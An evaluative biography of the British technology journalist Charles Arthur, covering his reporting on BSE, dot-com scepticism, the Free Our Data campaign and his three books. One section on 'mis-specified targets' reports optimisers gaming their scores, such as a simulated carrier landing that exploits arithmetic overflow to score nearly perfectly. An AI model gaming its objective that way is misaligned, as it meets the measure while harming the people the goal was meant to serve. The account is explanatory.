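# Charles Arthur: science and technology journalist, Guardian technology editor and author

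## Education and reporting before The Guardian

Charles Arthur is a British journalist and author who has written about science and technology for more than thirty years. He started in the trade and magazine press, joined The Independent, a London daily newspaper, in 1995, and left its staff in December 2004. After freelancing for most of a year, he became technology editor of The Guardian in November 2005. He stayed until 2014 and has freelanced since. He has written three books, Digital Wars (2012), Cyber Wars (2018) and Social Warming (2021). In 2018 he was a visiting fellow at the University of Cambridge, where, according to his literary agency, Pew Literary, he researched how time spent online affects people and polarises their opinions. He publishes The Overspill, a blog of extracts from other people's articles with his comments, and a newsletter called Social Warming.

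The career summary on Arthur's website doesn't mention a degree or university, and the biographies from his publishers and agent begin with his jobs. According to his author page at Kogan Page, which published *Digital Wars*, he worked at Computer Weekly (a trade paper for the computing industry), Business Magazine and New Scientist before joining The Independent.

### New Scientist and the anonymous remailers

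*Identity crisis on the Internet* (Arthur, 1995), published in New Scientist in March 1995, is a good example of his magazine work. It covered anonymous remailers, computers that forward e-mail after removing the header, which shows who sent the message and from where. Some remailers also gave each sender an alias and kept the real address on file so that replies could get through.

That file was a weak point. In February 1995 Finnish police served a warrant on Johan Helsingius, who ran one of the oldest remailers from Helsinki. Lawyers for the Church of Scientology had sought access to his database through Interpol to identify the sender of certain messages. Arthur listed this alongside other cases in which anonymous posting had defeated the law. Someone had posted details of a pre-trial hearing in the Rosemary West murder case to a newsgroup, although any British newspaper that printed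 them would have been in contempt of court. Someone else had published RC4, an encryption method that the American company RSA Data Security regarded as its secret.

Most of the article describes possible laws and ways round them. A ban on remailers would need every country to adopt it, and would take away a service that victims of abuse relied on. A rule that operators must know where each message came from would fail as soon as one person quoted another's encrypted text. A rule against forwarding encrypted messages would be hard to apply because such messages are hard to recognise, since a sender can hide text in a digital picture by altering the least significant bits of its pixels. Chris Smith, a Labour MP, favoured allowing only encryption that the government could unscramble with a court order, but RC4 was in circulation, so anyone determined enough could build their own encryption.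 Arthur concluded that regulation would most likely come from the operators themselves. One student who ran a remailer in Pittsburgh already refused to forward mail to the White House because he did not want a visit from the Secret Service.

Arthur relied on Timothy May, a Californian cryptography consultant, for many of the workarounds. May also told him that copyright as people then knew it was dead, but copyright has survived. Helsingius, who had vowed to fight any restriction, closed his remailer in August 1996 after a Finnish court ordered him to identify a user. The law had trouble with the technology, as Arthur wrote, but could be enforced much more easily against an operator whose name and address were known.

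### BSE at The Independent

Sources differ on Arthur's title at The Independent. He says he was technology editor for the whole period, Pew Literary calls him technology correspondent and then editor, and Kogan Page calls him science and technology editor. His bylines from 1995 and 1996 read "Science Correspondent". That title fits his first months there, when he wrote mostly about bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease), a fatal brain disease of cattle, and whether people could catch its human equivalent, Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), from beef.

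In December 1995 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, said there was "no conceivable risk" of BSE passing from cattle to people. Arthur (1995), in *Top scientist challenges official line on beef*, reported that the government's own senior adviser, Professor John Pattison, would not back him. Pattison, who chaired the advisory committee on the disease, said he could neither guarantee absolutely nor prove that BSE and human disease were unconnected. More than 1,150 schools had by then taken beef off their menus. Arthur also gave figures that favoured Dorrell's position, with 29 cases of CJD so far that year compared with 56 in 1994.

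Ministers gave up the reassurance on 20 March 1996. Macintyre, Hunt and Arthur (1996), in *We considered killing all the 11m cattle*, reported the committee's finding that BSE was the most likely explanation for ten unusual cases of CJD in people under 42, and an adviser's admission that the committee had considered slaughtering every cow in the country. They mistakenly wrote that the committee linked the ten cases to exposure after a 1989 ban on cattle offal, when the committee had written "before". Pattison, quoted later in the article, put the exposure in the middle to late 1980s.

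Two days later, in *Whistleblowers claim they warned of threat for years*, Arthur (1996) wrote about three scientists who had been warning of a human epidemic for years, without treating them as heroes. He credited Stephen Dealler with visiting abattoirs and finding that they often ignored government guidelines. Richard Lacey, a microbiologist who predicted that hundreds of thousands of people could develop CJD, had been right about salmonella, but colleagues thought he was too quick to talk to reporters about unfinished research. Harash Narang's view that a slow-acting virus caused BSE conflicted with peer-reviewed experiments. Critics also doubted the link to human disease that Narang had reported in 1990, because the first human cases that anyone could tie to BSE were only two years old.

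His April article looks less sound in hindsight. In *Where is the CJD epidemic?*, Arthur (1996) reported exclusive figures from the CJD Surveillance Unit in Edinburgh, which showed that doctors had referred 26 suspected cases since January. The unit usually confirmed about half of its referrals, which implied about 50 cases for the year, fewer than the 59 deaths in 1994. Arthur wrote that the figures did not justify the worldwide panic over beef and should counter fears of a link between BSE and CJD.

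The figures could not be used as evidence about the link in that way, because the total covered every kind of CJD and a handful of cases of a new strain would hardly show in it. Sheila Gore, a statistician whom Arthur quoted in the same article, said that as few as four cases of the new strain in a year could be the start of an epidemic. Pattison had put the incubation period at five to fifteen years, so low numbers in the spring of 1996 were weak evidence about the risk to people who had eaten infected beef in the late 1980s. Running totals were also unreliable. In December 1995 Arthur reported 29 cases for that year, but by his April article the figure had risen to 43 deaths.

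The link was real. According to *Prospect*, 173 people died of the disease after eating infected beef and three more after blood transfusions. Deaths peaked in 2000, four years after Arthur's article. He was closer to the truth about the size of the outbreak than Lacey, whose prediction was about a thousand times too high. But Arthur treated thin evidence about the outbreak's size as if it settled the cause. In October 1996, *Scientists urge BSE tests on monkeys* (Butler and Arthur, 1996) covered the call for further experiments.

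### The dot-com boom

The other story Arthur singles out from his Independent years is the dot-com boom, the rush of investment into internet companies that ended in a crash in 2000. At its height, according to The Independent's *They said they'd start a revolution* (2003), almost anyone with a half-formed plan to sell things online could raise money. Arthur writes that a study, which he does not name, found him the most sceptical journalist in Fleet Street (the London national press) about these companies' prospects.

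His articles do fit the description, though the ones about internet business date from after the crash, when it was easy to be doubtful. The best early evidence is *Caught in the Net and snared by the Web* (Arthur, 1996), an essay for the paper's tenth anniversary. In it he was enthusiastic about how networks had made distance matter less, but much less so about what companies were selling. He wrote that Microsoft's Windows 95 had received more publicity than any car, film or rocket, though it did nothing radically new, and that people bought it to feel that they belonged. He also thought that being connected had a drawback, because the office could now reach you on a mountain.

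By January 2003 Arthur was arguing against one of the industry's remaining hopes, that readers would pay for websites. *Look into the future* (Arthur, 2003) gave three reasons why they would not: another site always had much the same material, nobody knew how to set a price, and no secure system existed for very small payments. In an undated comment piece, the technology editor of The Independent, presumably Arthur, similarly argued that for every company that charged for access, a dozen personal sites would appear with the work of people who wanted no money for it. He said he had never missed The Wall Street Journal's site, because mailing lists gave him fresher insights from people with first-hand experience. The headline and introduction of *If you want something done, do it yourself* (Arthur, 2002) also show a preference for amateurs over companies, directing readers who want a preview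 of the future to "computer whizz-kids".

Arthur's argument about payment was sound as a forecast for 2003, and it held for most British newspapers for several years. The Times began charging for its site in 2010. His first reason was the strongest, though it was always weaker for publications whose material readers could not get elsewhere.

### Predictions for 2003, 2004 and 2005

The argument about paid websites came from the first of three lists of predictions that Arthur published in The Independent at the turn of the year. Such lists are useful for judging a technology reporter because he had to commit to his predictions before knowing the outcome.

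His predictions about computer chips did well. He expected Intel to release a cooler-running laptop processor, codenamed Banias, in about March 2003, and Intel did so that month. He expected Apple to move to a new IBM processor later in the year, and Apple announced its first computer with that chip in June. He also told readers not to expect an Apple machine with an Intel chip, because developers had just rewritten their programs for a new operating system and would have to do it all over again: "Not even Apple is that sadistic." He was right for 2003, but in June 2005 Apple announced that it would switch to Intel, largely because IBM's line had no suitable laptop chip. The first Intel Macs used a descendant of Banias. Arthur had discussed Banias and the idea of an Intel-based Apple machine on the same page without connecting them, though it is hard to see how anyone could have at the time.

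Arthur wanted internet providers to write contracts that let them sue any customer who sent spam. The United States tried legislation instead. By the end of the law's first year, spam had risen from between 50 and 60 per cent of all e-mail to perhaps 80 per cent, according to Memex's *Nigerian widows celebrate first anniversary of US anti-spam act*.

In *The shape of things to come*, his forecasts for 2005, Arthur called his 2004 list "largely borne out", but conceded that the importance of security had not been obvious at the start of that year, so he put crime and security first in the new list. He expected hackers to give up headline-grabbing viruses for quieter methods, because spammers and criminals were now paying them.

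Several of the forecasts for 2005 came true almost to the letter. He said that at least one site would start selling music videos for download, and Apple's iTunes store did so in October. He thought the sales would at last create a market for Microsoft's portable video player; Apple launched a video iPod the same day and took the market itself. He said no genuine virus or worm would appear for Apple's OS X operating system before the end of the year, and the first widely reported one arrived in February 2006. (Whoever wrote the introduction to the article had promised readers "an Apple virus".)

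Arthur was generally right about where a technology was heading, and most of his mistakes came from expecting changes too soon. He predicted that Microsoft's Internet Explorer would fall from 95 per cent of the browser market to below 75 per cent. By most counts it still had more than 80 per cent at the end of 2005, and it took about three more years to fall below 75. He also expected an iPod with wi-fi, which Apple did not release until 2007. He predicted that Toshiba, Gateway or Hewlett-Packard would follow IBM in leaving the personal computer business, but all three were still in it a year later. Some of his other predictions, such as that spyware would "continue to flourish", were almost certain to come true.

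### Freelance work in 2005

Arthur had left the paper's staff by the time that last list could be checked. During 2005 he kept a weekly column in The Independent and wrote for Netimperative and The Register, a British technology news site with a mocking house style. By his own account, his subjects at The Register included avian flu, the prospects for fusion power and Dell's decision to close its customer service forums because customers were too critical.

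The most widely circulated of these stories was about the iPod nano, which Apple (2005) had launched on 7 September. The player was thinner than a pencil, had a colour screen for photographs, and sold for £139 or £179 depending on memory. On 23 September Arthur reported in The Register that the screen scratched very easily. Neowin's *iPod Nano Owners in Screen Scratch Trauma* reproduces the opening of his story. Arthur drew on a public thread of 188 posts on Apple's discussion boards and added a reply from Jon Rubinstein, the head of Apple's iPod division, who said the nano was made of the hardest polycarbonate and asked, "You keep it in a pocket with your keys?"

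Arthur says his story prompted other media to cover the scratches on the Monday, and the dates partly support him. Slashdot's *iPod nano Owners In Screen Scratch Trauma* (2005), published on the Sunday, credited The Register and drew hundreds of comments. On the Monday, Hines (2005) covered the scratches for the trade magazine eWeek in *Complaints Pile Up Over Nanos Display*, by which time Apple's thread had passed 450 posts. Arthur was early, but the story would probably have come out anyway, because any reporter could have found that thread and one dissatisfied owner had set up a website about the nano's faults.

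On the Tuesday, The Register's *Apple's iPod Nano screen woes deepen* (2005) reported that Apple had "no comment", counted 583 posts and predicted that the company would ignore the fuss and quietly use a harder plastic. The next day, 28 September, Apple responded with an offer covering cracked screens, ABC News' *Apple Offers Replacements For Flawed iPods* (2005) reported, but it did not accept that the nano scratched more easily than earlier iPods. An American buyer, Jason Tomczak, then sued, claiming that even a paper towel could mark the player, and sought to represent millions of other buyers, according to Pinsent Masons' *apple sued over defective nano design*. In November Arthur returned to a staff job, at The Guardian.

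## Technology editor of The Guardian, 2005 to 2014

In his new job, Arthur edited Technology, The Guardian's Thursday supplement. The paper had started it on 20 October 1983 as Futures Micro Guardian, according to Nigel (2009) in *Salve-Thursday's Guardian Tech*. By 2009 the supplement was losing advertising and the paper was looking for savings. Battisby asked Arthur in *Guardian technology supplement faces axe or merger* whether readers now preferred the website. Arthur said he didn't think that was true at all: "We have a huge readership in print."

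The last issue of the print supplement came out on 17 December 2009. *Why the Guardian is killing technology print supplement* reproduces Arthur's explanation that classified job advertisements had moved to websites, including The Guardian's own, and that the recession had made things worse. He then ran the paper's technology coverage online, where his team updated it throughout the day. Games coverage stayed in print, moving to the G2 section in January 2010, as GamesIndustry.biz's *Guardian games coverage moves to G2* reported.

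Kogan Page lists WikiLeaks, Anonymous and LulzSec among the stories he worked on. WikiLeaks published leaked American military and diplomatic documents in 2010, some of them in partnership with The Guardian. Anonymous was a loose group of hackers and activists, and LulzSec was a small offshoot that broke into company and government systems in 2011. Pew Literary also mentions the pursuit of LulzSec, but neither biography lists his articles or describes his part in the coverage.

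### Free Our Data

In March 2006, Arthur and the journalist Michael Cross started Free Our Data, the campaign Arthur singles out as his achievement from his time at the paper. They wanted the government to let anyone reuse, for free, the non-personal data that public bodies collected. Their main target was Ordnance Survey, Britain's national mapping agency, because of how it was funded.

Ordnance Survey began in 1791 by making maps for the army and navy, and taxes had paid for it for most of its history. In 1999 it became a trading fund, a public body that must cover most of its costs from sales. In 2005–06 it had a turnover of £105m and returned £7.9m to the government, according to *Ordnance Survey*, a report by MPs on the Communities and Local Government Committee. The walking maps sold in bookshops were a tiny part of the business. Most of its income came from licensing a digital master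 map, which surveyors changed up to 5,000 times a day and no competitor could afford to duplicate.

Under those licences, a customer had to specify exactly what it would do with the data, and needed another licence to do anything else. Some licences barred companies from making products that competed with Ordnance Survey's own, until the government had that clause removed. The Ministry of Defence, whose predecessor had founded the agency, told the MPs that it was uncertain how it could use the data it bought.

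Arthur and Cross made their case on 9 March 2006 in the article "Give us back our crown jewels". According to the campaign's website, Free Our Data, up to half of Ordnance Survey's income came from public bodies, so taxpayers were already paying for much of the data and then had to pay again to use it. The charges and copyright terms also discouraged people from building new services. Many of those people were using maps from Google, an American company, instead. In April, Arthur said the aim was to persuade the government to "abandon copyright on essential national data", according to Open Access News' *Progress of the Free Our Data campaign* (2006).

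Besides the complaint about paying twice, the campaign made an economic argument. Surveying the country costs the same however many people use the results, and one more copy of a digital map costs almost nothing. Any price therefore turns away some people who would have used the data, and the country loses whatever they would have made with it. Arthur and Cross held that this loss was bigger than the income from charging.

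### The economic evidence

The early figures were large but did not test that claim. Oxera's *Public information, private profit* (2005) valued public-sector information in Europe at around €68bn a year and noted that American agencies typically gave theirs away. But that figure covered all the information, and most of the value might have existed whether agencies charged for the information or gave it away.

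In December 2006 the Office of Fair Trading's *The commercial use of public information (CUPI)* (2006) estimated that the British market for public information could double in value to £1bn a year. The office's chief executive, John Fingleton, described the missing £500m as the cost of monopoly public bodies. A post by Suber (2006), whose blog followed the campaign, included the argument that the tax on £500m would easily cover the £50m that Ordnance Survey needed from private customers.

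That reply overstated what the figure showed. The £500m covered the whole public information sector, and the Office of Fair Trading expected to recover it through fairer access, pricing and licensing, with charges still in place. The office considered free data but noted that the main agencies would then need more public money, and it left the question to central government.

The Treasury and the business department commissioned *Models of Public Sector Information Provision via Trading Funds* (Newbery, Bently and Pollock, 2008), which compared charging enough to cover costs with charging only for the cost of one more copy, which is roughly zero for digital data. At Ordnance Survey, the study looked at the detailed large-scale map and the transport network data, which together brought in about £70m of the agency's £114m revenue in 2006–07.

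They estimated that making this data free would benefit society by about £168m a year. The Treasury would have to replace the roughly £30m a year that Ordnance Survey would lose from customers outside government, but extra tax revenue would reduce the cost to about £12m, leaving a net gain of about £156m.

These results depended on assumptions about how much demand would grow if the data became free, and how much further value reuse would create. Ordnance Survey did not supply sales quantities or revenue for individual products, so the authors had to estimate demand partly from studies of similar information. They still found a net gain under their most cautious plausible assumptions. Pollock had founded the Open Knowledge Foundation, which campaigned for open data, so he was not neutral. Even so, the study was much better evidence for Arthur and Cross's claim than they had when they started.

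### The case for charging

Ed Parsons, Ordnance Survey's chief technology officer when the campaign began, thought Arthur and Cross had got it badly wrong. In *Guardian article just plain wrong !!*, Parsons (2006) argued that somebody always has to pay for collecting and maintaining maps, and that politicians with a limited budget would rather spend it on hospitals and schools. He said some American map data was decades out of date because it depended on political funding. Microsoft had used such data in a map that did not show Apple's offices in Cupertino.

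He soon had a British example when, in October 2006, the government stopped paying Ordnance Survey to map remote areas that a private company might not bother with. The arrangement had been worth 11 per cent of the agency's turnover in 2004–05. The campaign quoted Parsons's warning that changes in remote parts of Scotland could go unmapped for years, which would matter if there were another disaster like the Lockerbie air crash. Parsons (2007) replied that this was an argument against the campaign, because when money was tight the government had cut the only part of the work it funded directly.

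The MPs largely agreed with him. They wrote that Ordnance Survey "costs the taxpayer nothing" and that a fall in its income could affect the quality of its data. The Communities and Local Government Committee also welcomed Ordnance Survey's commitment to keep mapping rural areas without the subsidy.

The campaign replied that taxpayers were already paying, through public bodies that bought the maps. Newbery and colleagues put the public sector's share of revenue at 49 per cent, so taxpayers paid "nothing" only in the sense that they gave no direct subsidy. But the public bodies were paying for maps they needed, just as they paid for software, and the rest of the revenue came from people who would stop paying if the data were free.

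Newbery and colleagues had a better answer on upkeep. They argued that data quality depends on how the government regulates an agency and whether the government keeps its funding promises, and that an agency can do well or badly under any charging policy. They suggested that the government make binding long-term agreements with agencies, like those it has with train companies, and noted that the Met Office already received about £125m a year from government. The agreements would have to be binding because ministers can easily withdraw an ordinary grant, as the Scottish example shows.

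Parsons and the campaign agreed more than their exchanges suggest. He would not defend Ordnance Survey's licences, and he thought the agency could give some users some data for free at little cost to itself.

### The 2010 release

After a year, Parsons thought the campaign had perhaps raised awareness but made no impression on politicians. According to Pollock's *Results of the Trading Funds Review*, the government's review of trading funds later promised simpler licences and data at low or marginal cost "where possible", but left the charges largely intact.

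The change came when the prime minister, Gordon Brown, took up the cause. He had brought in Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, to help open up government data. Berners-Lee worked on it with Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist at Southampton. On 17 November 2009 Brown announced that some Ordnance Survey maps would become free, The American Surveyor reported. Arthur also credits Tom Watson, Jim Knight and Michael Wills, Labour MPs who served as ministers under Brown.

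The campaign kept pressing for details. Ministers had said a public consultation would open in the week of 14 December. Near the end of that week, the campaign complained on its blog that nobody at the department was answering the phone, adding, "Helluva way to organise a consultation," as grough's *OS map data* (2009) reported. The consultation document appeared on 23 December. According to The Register (2009), the government preferred a staged move to more open data but was struggling to persuade bodies such as Royal Mail, which made money from its postal address file.

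Mapperz (2009), in *'Ordnance Survey Free' 23rd December 2009*, listed the products that the government proposed to release, including digital versions of the 1:25,000 and 1:50,000 maps, the scales that walkers use. But SK53, in *OS Consultation Thoughts*, noted that the consultation also said that free versions might reduce sales of paper maps in places such as national parks, and that some sheets might no longer be worth producing.

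Ordnance Survey released its free data on 1 April 2010 without either of the walking maps. Open Knowledge Foundation's *Ordnance Survey opens up UK mapping data* (2010) lists street maps, administrative boundaries, postcode locations and several less detailed maps of the whole country among the free data. Anyone could now reuse them, including in commercial products. For some users the saving was substantial. By Newbery and colleagues' figures, a company had been paying £17,548 a year for national coverage from one of the products, Meridian 2.

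In *Ordnance Survey*, Wightman gave "all credit" for the release to Arthur and the campaign, but he still faced a bill of more than £10,000 a year for the walking maps he needed for his website on Scottish land ownership. Parsons, who by then worked for Google, had already called the campaign a "victory" in *Guardian Tech : The end of paper* (2009).

Becky Hogge interviewed many of those involved for a study of open data, Barefoot into Cyberspace's *Data dot dot dot* (2010). She found that the policy needed skilled civil servants who understood the idea and politicians with a reason to want it, as well as campaigners. That seems right, since the Guardian had been arguing for the policy for more than three years before Brown acted. Without the campaign, though, he might well have left Ordnance Survey out.

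### Did the campaign succeed?

Arthur wrote in about 2011 that the campaign had "pretty much succeeded", and that the new coalition government's transparency policy echoed all its aims. This is a fair description of the general direction of policy. Hogge could hardly think of another idea that had moved so quickly from the fringe to the centre.

It is too generous about Ordnance Survey. The £168m estimate was based on the detailed large-scale map and the main transport data, which users still had to pay for after the 2010 release. The release therefore didn't deliver the benefit that Newbery and colleagues had predicted, or test their prediction.

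The trading fund model also survived, although Arthur describes it as a particular focus of the campaign. *The wider beneficial use of Ordnance Survey data* (2013), an appeal for evidence posted on the government's data site, still argued that the model locked up considerable economic potential. The Open Data User Group's *Ordnance Survey licensing restrictions on public sector data use and re-use* (July 2013) called restrictive licences one of the barriers that users of British map data mentioned most often.

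Ordnance Survey became a government-owned company in 2015. The government still expects Ordnance Survey to support itself and pay a dividend, and it sells premium data alongside its free products, according to the Greater Manchester Combined Authority. Since July 2020 developers have been able to use the detailed map free up to a limit. The campaign achieved perhaps half of what Arthur asked for in April 2006, which was an end to copyright on essential national data.

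### The Fire Phone and the PlayBook

Arthur also used public data to find out what companies preferred not to announce. The best documented example is his estimate of how many people were using the Fire Phone, Amazon's first smartphone, which went on sale in the United States on 25 July 2014. Amazon never published sales figures for its devices.

Arthur started with data from Chitika, an advertising network that had analysed tens of millions of smartphone advertisements. GeekWire reported that the Fire Phone accounted for 0.02 per cent of them between 25 July and 14 August. Arthur used a less rounded figure, 0.015 per cent, according to T3's *Amazon's Fire Phone flops at under 35,000 sales*. He also took the research company comScore's estimate of 173 million smartphones in the country and raised it to between 175 million and 177 million, according to Trusted Reviews' *Amazon Fire Phone may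 have sold just 35,000 units*.

If the Fire Phone's share of advertisements matched its share of all smartphones, about 26,000 were in use (0.015 per cent of 175 million). Arthur raised this estimate to about 33,000 because some owners might not have been browsing pages with advertisements. He concluded that there were unlikely to be more than about 35,000 in use after 20 days.

The method was clever, but the upper limit was less certain than it sounded. Rounding matters a lot with a share this small. 0.02 per cent of 175 million is already 35,000, and the same allowance for light browsing would raise that to about 44,000. Chitika's figure also covered the whole period, when people were still buying the phone. If sales were steady, the average number in use would have been only about half the number at the end. Phones in shops or unopened boxes would not show up, so several websites went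 too far when they reported his figure as sales.

Even three times the estimated 35,000 Fire Phone sales would have been a very poor start for a company of Amazon's size. Amazon had not responded to Arthur's request for comment when he published, BGR noted. In October 2014 Amazon took a charge of about $170m, mostly for unsold Fire Phones and commitments to suppliers, and said it still had $83m worth of the phones in stock. The accounts confirmed that the phone had failed but did not give the number sold, so nobody can check the estimate against a real total. Amazon had discontinued the phone by September 2015, according to Fortune (2015).

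Pew Literary credits Arthur with a similar scoop about the PlayBook, a tablet computer from the maker of the BlackBerry phone. He again combined separate pieces of public data, this time to show that the company had a huge stock of unsold PlayBooks. The company's accounts support his main point, since it took a $485m charge on its PlayBook inventory in December 2011.

Arthur left his post as technology editor later in 2014 but continued to write for The Guardian as a freelance. He had written his first book, *Digital Wars*, while in the job.

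## The three books: Digital Wars, Cyber Wars and Social Warming

### Digital Wars

*Digital Wars* (2012) is a history of the competition between Apple, Google and Microsoft from 1998 to Steve Jobs's death in autumn 2011. Arthur wanted to explain how the three companies' ranking had changed so quickly. At the end of 1998 Microsoft was worth $344.6bn and Apple $5.4bn. By mid-2011 Apple was worth $346.7bn and Microsoft $214.3bn, according to ITWriting's review, *Digital Wars by Charles Arthur*.

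Arthur covered the contests one market at a time: search, digital music, smartphones and tablets. One example is Microsoft's Kin phone. Microsoft bought Danger, a company with a strong mobile team, in February 2008, then lost 18 months rewriting Danger's software to run on a version of Windows. By the time the phone was ready, the American network Verizon no longer wanted it, and it was on sale for only 48 days. Arthur concluded, according to getAbstract's *Digital Wars* (2012), that the company that ends up ruling a market is the one that can offer customers something irresistible and still make a profit, not the first to enter it.

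ITWriting's reviewer thought Digital Wars a great read, but found it best on Apple, thin on Google and unclear about why Microsoft had done so badly. The reviewer also noted that Arthur left out some of Microsoft's successes, such as Windows Server. That omission matters more now, because Microsoft recovered largely by selling cloud computing to businesses, and in November 2018 it briefly overtook Apple as the world's most valuable company. The second edition, published in 2014, was too early to cover this recovery. According to Kogan Page, it added Samsung as a rival and a chapter on how China went from assembling smartphones to being the biggest business in them.

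### Cyber Wars

In *Cyber Wars* (2018), Arthur reconstructed well-known hacks to find out how the attackers got in, what damage they did and what would have stopped them. He covered the hacks of Sony Pictures, the security firm HBGary, the retailer TJX, the British telecoms company TalkTalk and the e-mails of Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, John Podesta. He also covered ransomware and Mirai, malicious software that took over internet-connected devices.

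The TalkTalk hackers got in through old web pages that the company acquired when it bought Tiscali's British business in 2009. The pages were connected to a customer database, but TalkTalk neither removed nor secured them. Its database software also had a bug for which a fix had been available for more than three and a half years, according to *TalkTalk cyber attack*, a timeline by the ICO, the data protection regulator. Attackers exploited the pages in July 2015 and again in September, but TalkTalk did nothing because it wasn't monitoring them. In October an attacker reached the personal details of 156,959 customers, including the bank details of 15,656. The regulator fined TalkTalk £400,000, its largest fine up to then. TalkTalk put the total cost of the attack at up to £60m and blamed it for the loss of 95,000 customers, Digital TV Europe's *TalkTalk loses 101,000 customers in wake of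 cyber attack* (2016) reported.

Arthur concluded that no device will ever be completely secure. He suggested that there may be shipwrecks as long as there are ships, according to Rowe's review, *Cyber Wars*. In *Book Review*, written for the security publication Virus Bulletin, Grooten (2018) welcomed Arthur's book as a record of cases the industry tends to forget, but thought its last chapter too pessimistic. Grooten argued that people who understand past attacks get better at anticipating new ones. The TalkTalk case supports this argument, since the attacker used a method specialists had understood for more than ten years.

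### The idea of social warming

Arthur's third book grew out of his 2018 fellowship at Cambridge, in a project on technology and democracy. He told The Hub, a Canadian publication, that he had done polling during the fellowship and found that the people who spent the most time online held the most radical political views. He took this as a sign that being online might radicalise people, but it could just as easily mean that people with radical views have more reason to go online.

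*Social Warming* came out in June 2021. Arthur said he started thinking about the title after the 2016 American presidential election, in which tiny shifts in a few states decided the result, just as small changes in temperature can have large effects, such as melting ice. He also compared bad-tempered posts to driving. One drive to the supermarket makes no noticeable difference to the climate, but everyone's driving adds up, and he thought everyone's bad-tempered posts added up in the same way to raise the "social temperature".

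A review in The Guardian called *Social Warming* "coolly prosecutorial". A reader's review, Status-Q's *Required Reading* (2021), called it superb and explained that the title refers to climate change because millions of mostly harmless interactions can together do serious damage. The comparison makes that point well, but it also makes Arthur's theory sound more certain than it was. Climate scientists know how carbon dioxide traps heat and can measure the warming, whereas in 2021 researchers still disagreed about whether social networks were making people more hostile.

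### From attention to anger

Arthur argued that social networks try to increase engagement, the time and activity that users give a platform, because it earns them more money. They do this with recommendation algorithms, software that chooses what each user sees next, usually by predicting what will hold attention. Because outrage holds attention very well, the algorithms show people things that make them angry. People reply with angry posts of their own, which the algorithms can then show to others. Arthur thought politicians responded to this too, because those with extreme views attracted more followers than those who looked for compromise.

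The algorithms can produce this result without anyone intending it. Arthur told The Hub that they "don't know that they're picking outrage" and only register that people stay on the site. He was more critical of the people in charge. In *Excerpt* (Arthur, 2021), from the book's chapter on regulation, he quoted Mark Zuckerberg's remark that people developed planes first and took care of flight safety afterwards. Arthur wrote that the networks had taken the same attitude and grown rich, while everyone else had to live with the consequences.

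Arthur was also interested in scissor statements, a term he took from a short story by the blogger Scott Alexander. A scissor statement splits any group into people who agree and people who disagree, with no middle position. One of Arthur's examples was "critical race theory", a phrase he thought people were for or against without knowing what it meant. Arguments over these statements never end, so they generate a lot of engagement.

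Good evidence links anger to engagement. Facebook's own researchers found that its ranking algorithm favoured posts that drew emoji reactions, especially the angry one, according to the Shorenstein Center's *Social media is designed to create strong emotions*. The company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and abuse. Arthur explains the link by suggesting that prehistoric tribes needed outrage to punish people who broke their rules. This is much more speculative, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

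### Mis-specified targets

To explain how a company could cause harm without meaning to, Arthur used cases in which an automated system achieved the goal its makers had set, but that goal differed from what they wanted. He returned to these cases in a 2022 newsletter, *The approaching tsunami of addictive AI-created content will overwhelm us*.

The clearest example is a simulated landing on an aircraft carrier. A researcher used a program that produced many methods of stopping a plane on the deck, kept the ones that scored best and varied them again. The winning method stopped the planes but would have killed the pilots. It applied a force so large that the number overflowed the simulator's arithmetic and registered as almost zero, which earned a nearly perfect score.

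Arthur's bookselling example involved programs that competed to sell the same book on Amazon without checking whether the price was reasonable. In the best-known case, in 2011, one seller's program priced a biology book at 0.9983 times its rival's price, to be slightly cheaper, while the rival's program set its price at about 1.2706 times the first seller's. Either rule would have been harmless if a person had been setting the other price, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.27 each round (0.9983 × 1.2706), until the book was on offer for more than $23m.

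The example of Breakout, an arcade game in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, fits less well. DeepMind, Google's AI company, trained one of its first systems on the game by giving it the screen image and the score. The system learned to dig a tunnel at the side of the wall so that the ball bounced around behind it and cleared the bricks from the back. This is a good example of software finding an unexpected method, but the method produced the high score that DeepMind wanted.

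Arthur's argument relied most on the example of YouTube, whose algorithm aimed to increase the time people spent watching, regardless of quality. Arthur wrote that the company discovered this was radicalising viewers. Watch time is a poor measure of what is good for viewers, but it is much less clear that pursuing it radicalised many of them. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) noted in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that earlier studies of YouTube's algorithm had found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which people see only what they already agree with.

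YouTube also differs from the other cases because it gained from the mistake. It made money from watch time, so correcting the target would have cost it revenue. The makers in the other cases had good reason to correct theirs, since nobody wanted dead pilots or a $23m textbook.

### Myanmar

Arthur knew it was hard to say what societies would have been like without social media. He thought Myanmar came close to answering the question, because it had almost no internet until about 2010 and then rapidly adopted smartphones and Facebook. In his account, Facebook made latent hostility between the country's ethnic groups escalate. In August 2017 the army began a campaign of killing and burning that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. United Nations investigators found evidence of genocidal intent.

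Facebook did contribute to this, and conceded in 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence. But the hostility was already open before Facebook arrived. Riots in Rakhine state in 2012 forced more than 100,000 people, most of them Rohingya, from their homes, and cheap mobile connections reached the country only in 2014. Army officers also ran fake Facebook pages to spread hatred of the Rohingya. Facebook may not have intended the result, but some of its users did, and they would have posted the same material whatever the algorithm promoted. Myanmar is strong evidence that a badly moderated network can make a violent conflict worse, but weaker evidence for Arthur's more general claim that the ordinary pursuit of engagement divides people who would otherwise get along.

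Arthur also argued that social media can affect a country even when few of its people are online. He described opposition figures abroad using Facebook to build support in Ethiopia, where very few people had internet access, and the country's rulers cutting off the internet when they feared political organising. The few Ethiopians who were online passed on what they read to everyone else.

### Experiments on real feeds

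Researchers can test the general claim by changing the feeds of randomly chosen users and comparing those users with others whose feeds stay the same. Most of these experiments measure affective polarisation, which is how much people dislike the other political side. Researchers ask people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 and calculate the gap between the two ratings.

The first large experiments on this came out in 2023. Academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had changed users' feeds during the 2020 American election. In one experiment, they showed users the newest posts first instead of letting the algorithm choose. More than 20,000 people took part on Facebook and about as many on Instagram, according to the journalist Mathew Ingram. IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reported that these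 users spent much less time on the platforms, so Arthur was right that the algorithms raise engagement. But their political attitudes did not change. Attitudes also stayed the same when the academics removed reshared posts or showed people less from sources they agreed with, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*.

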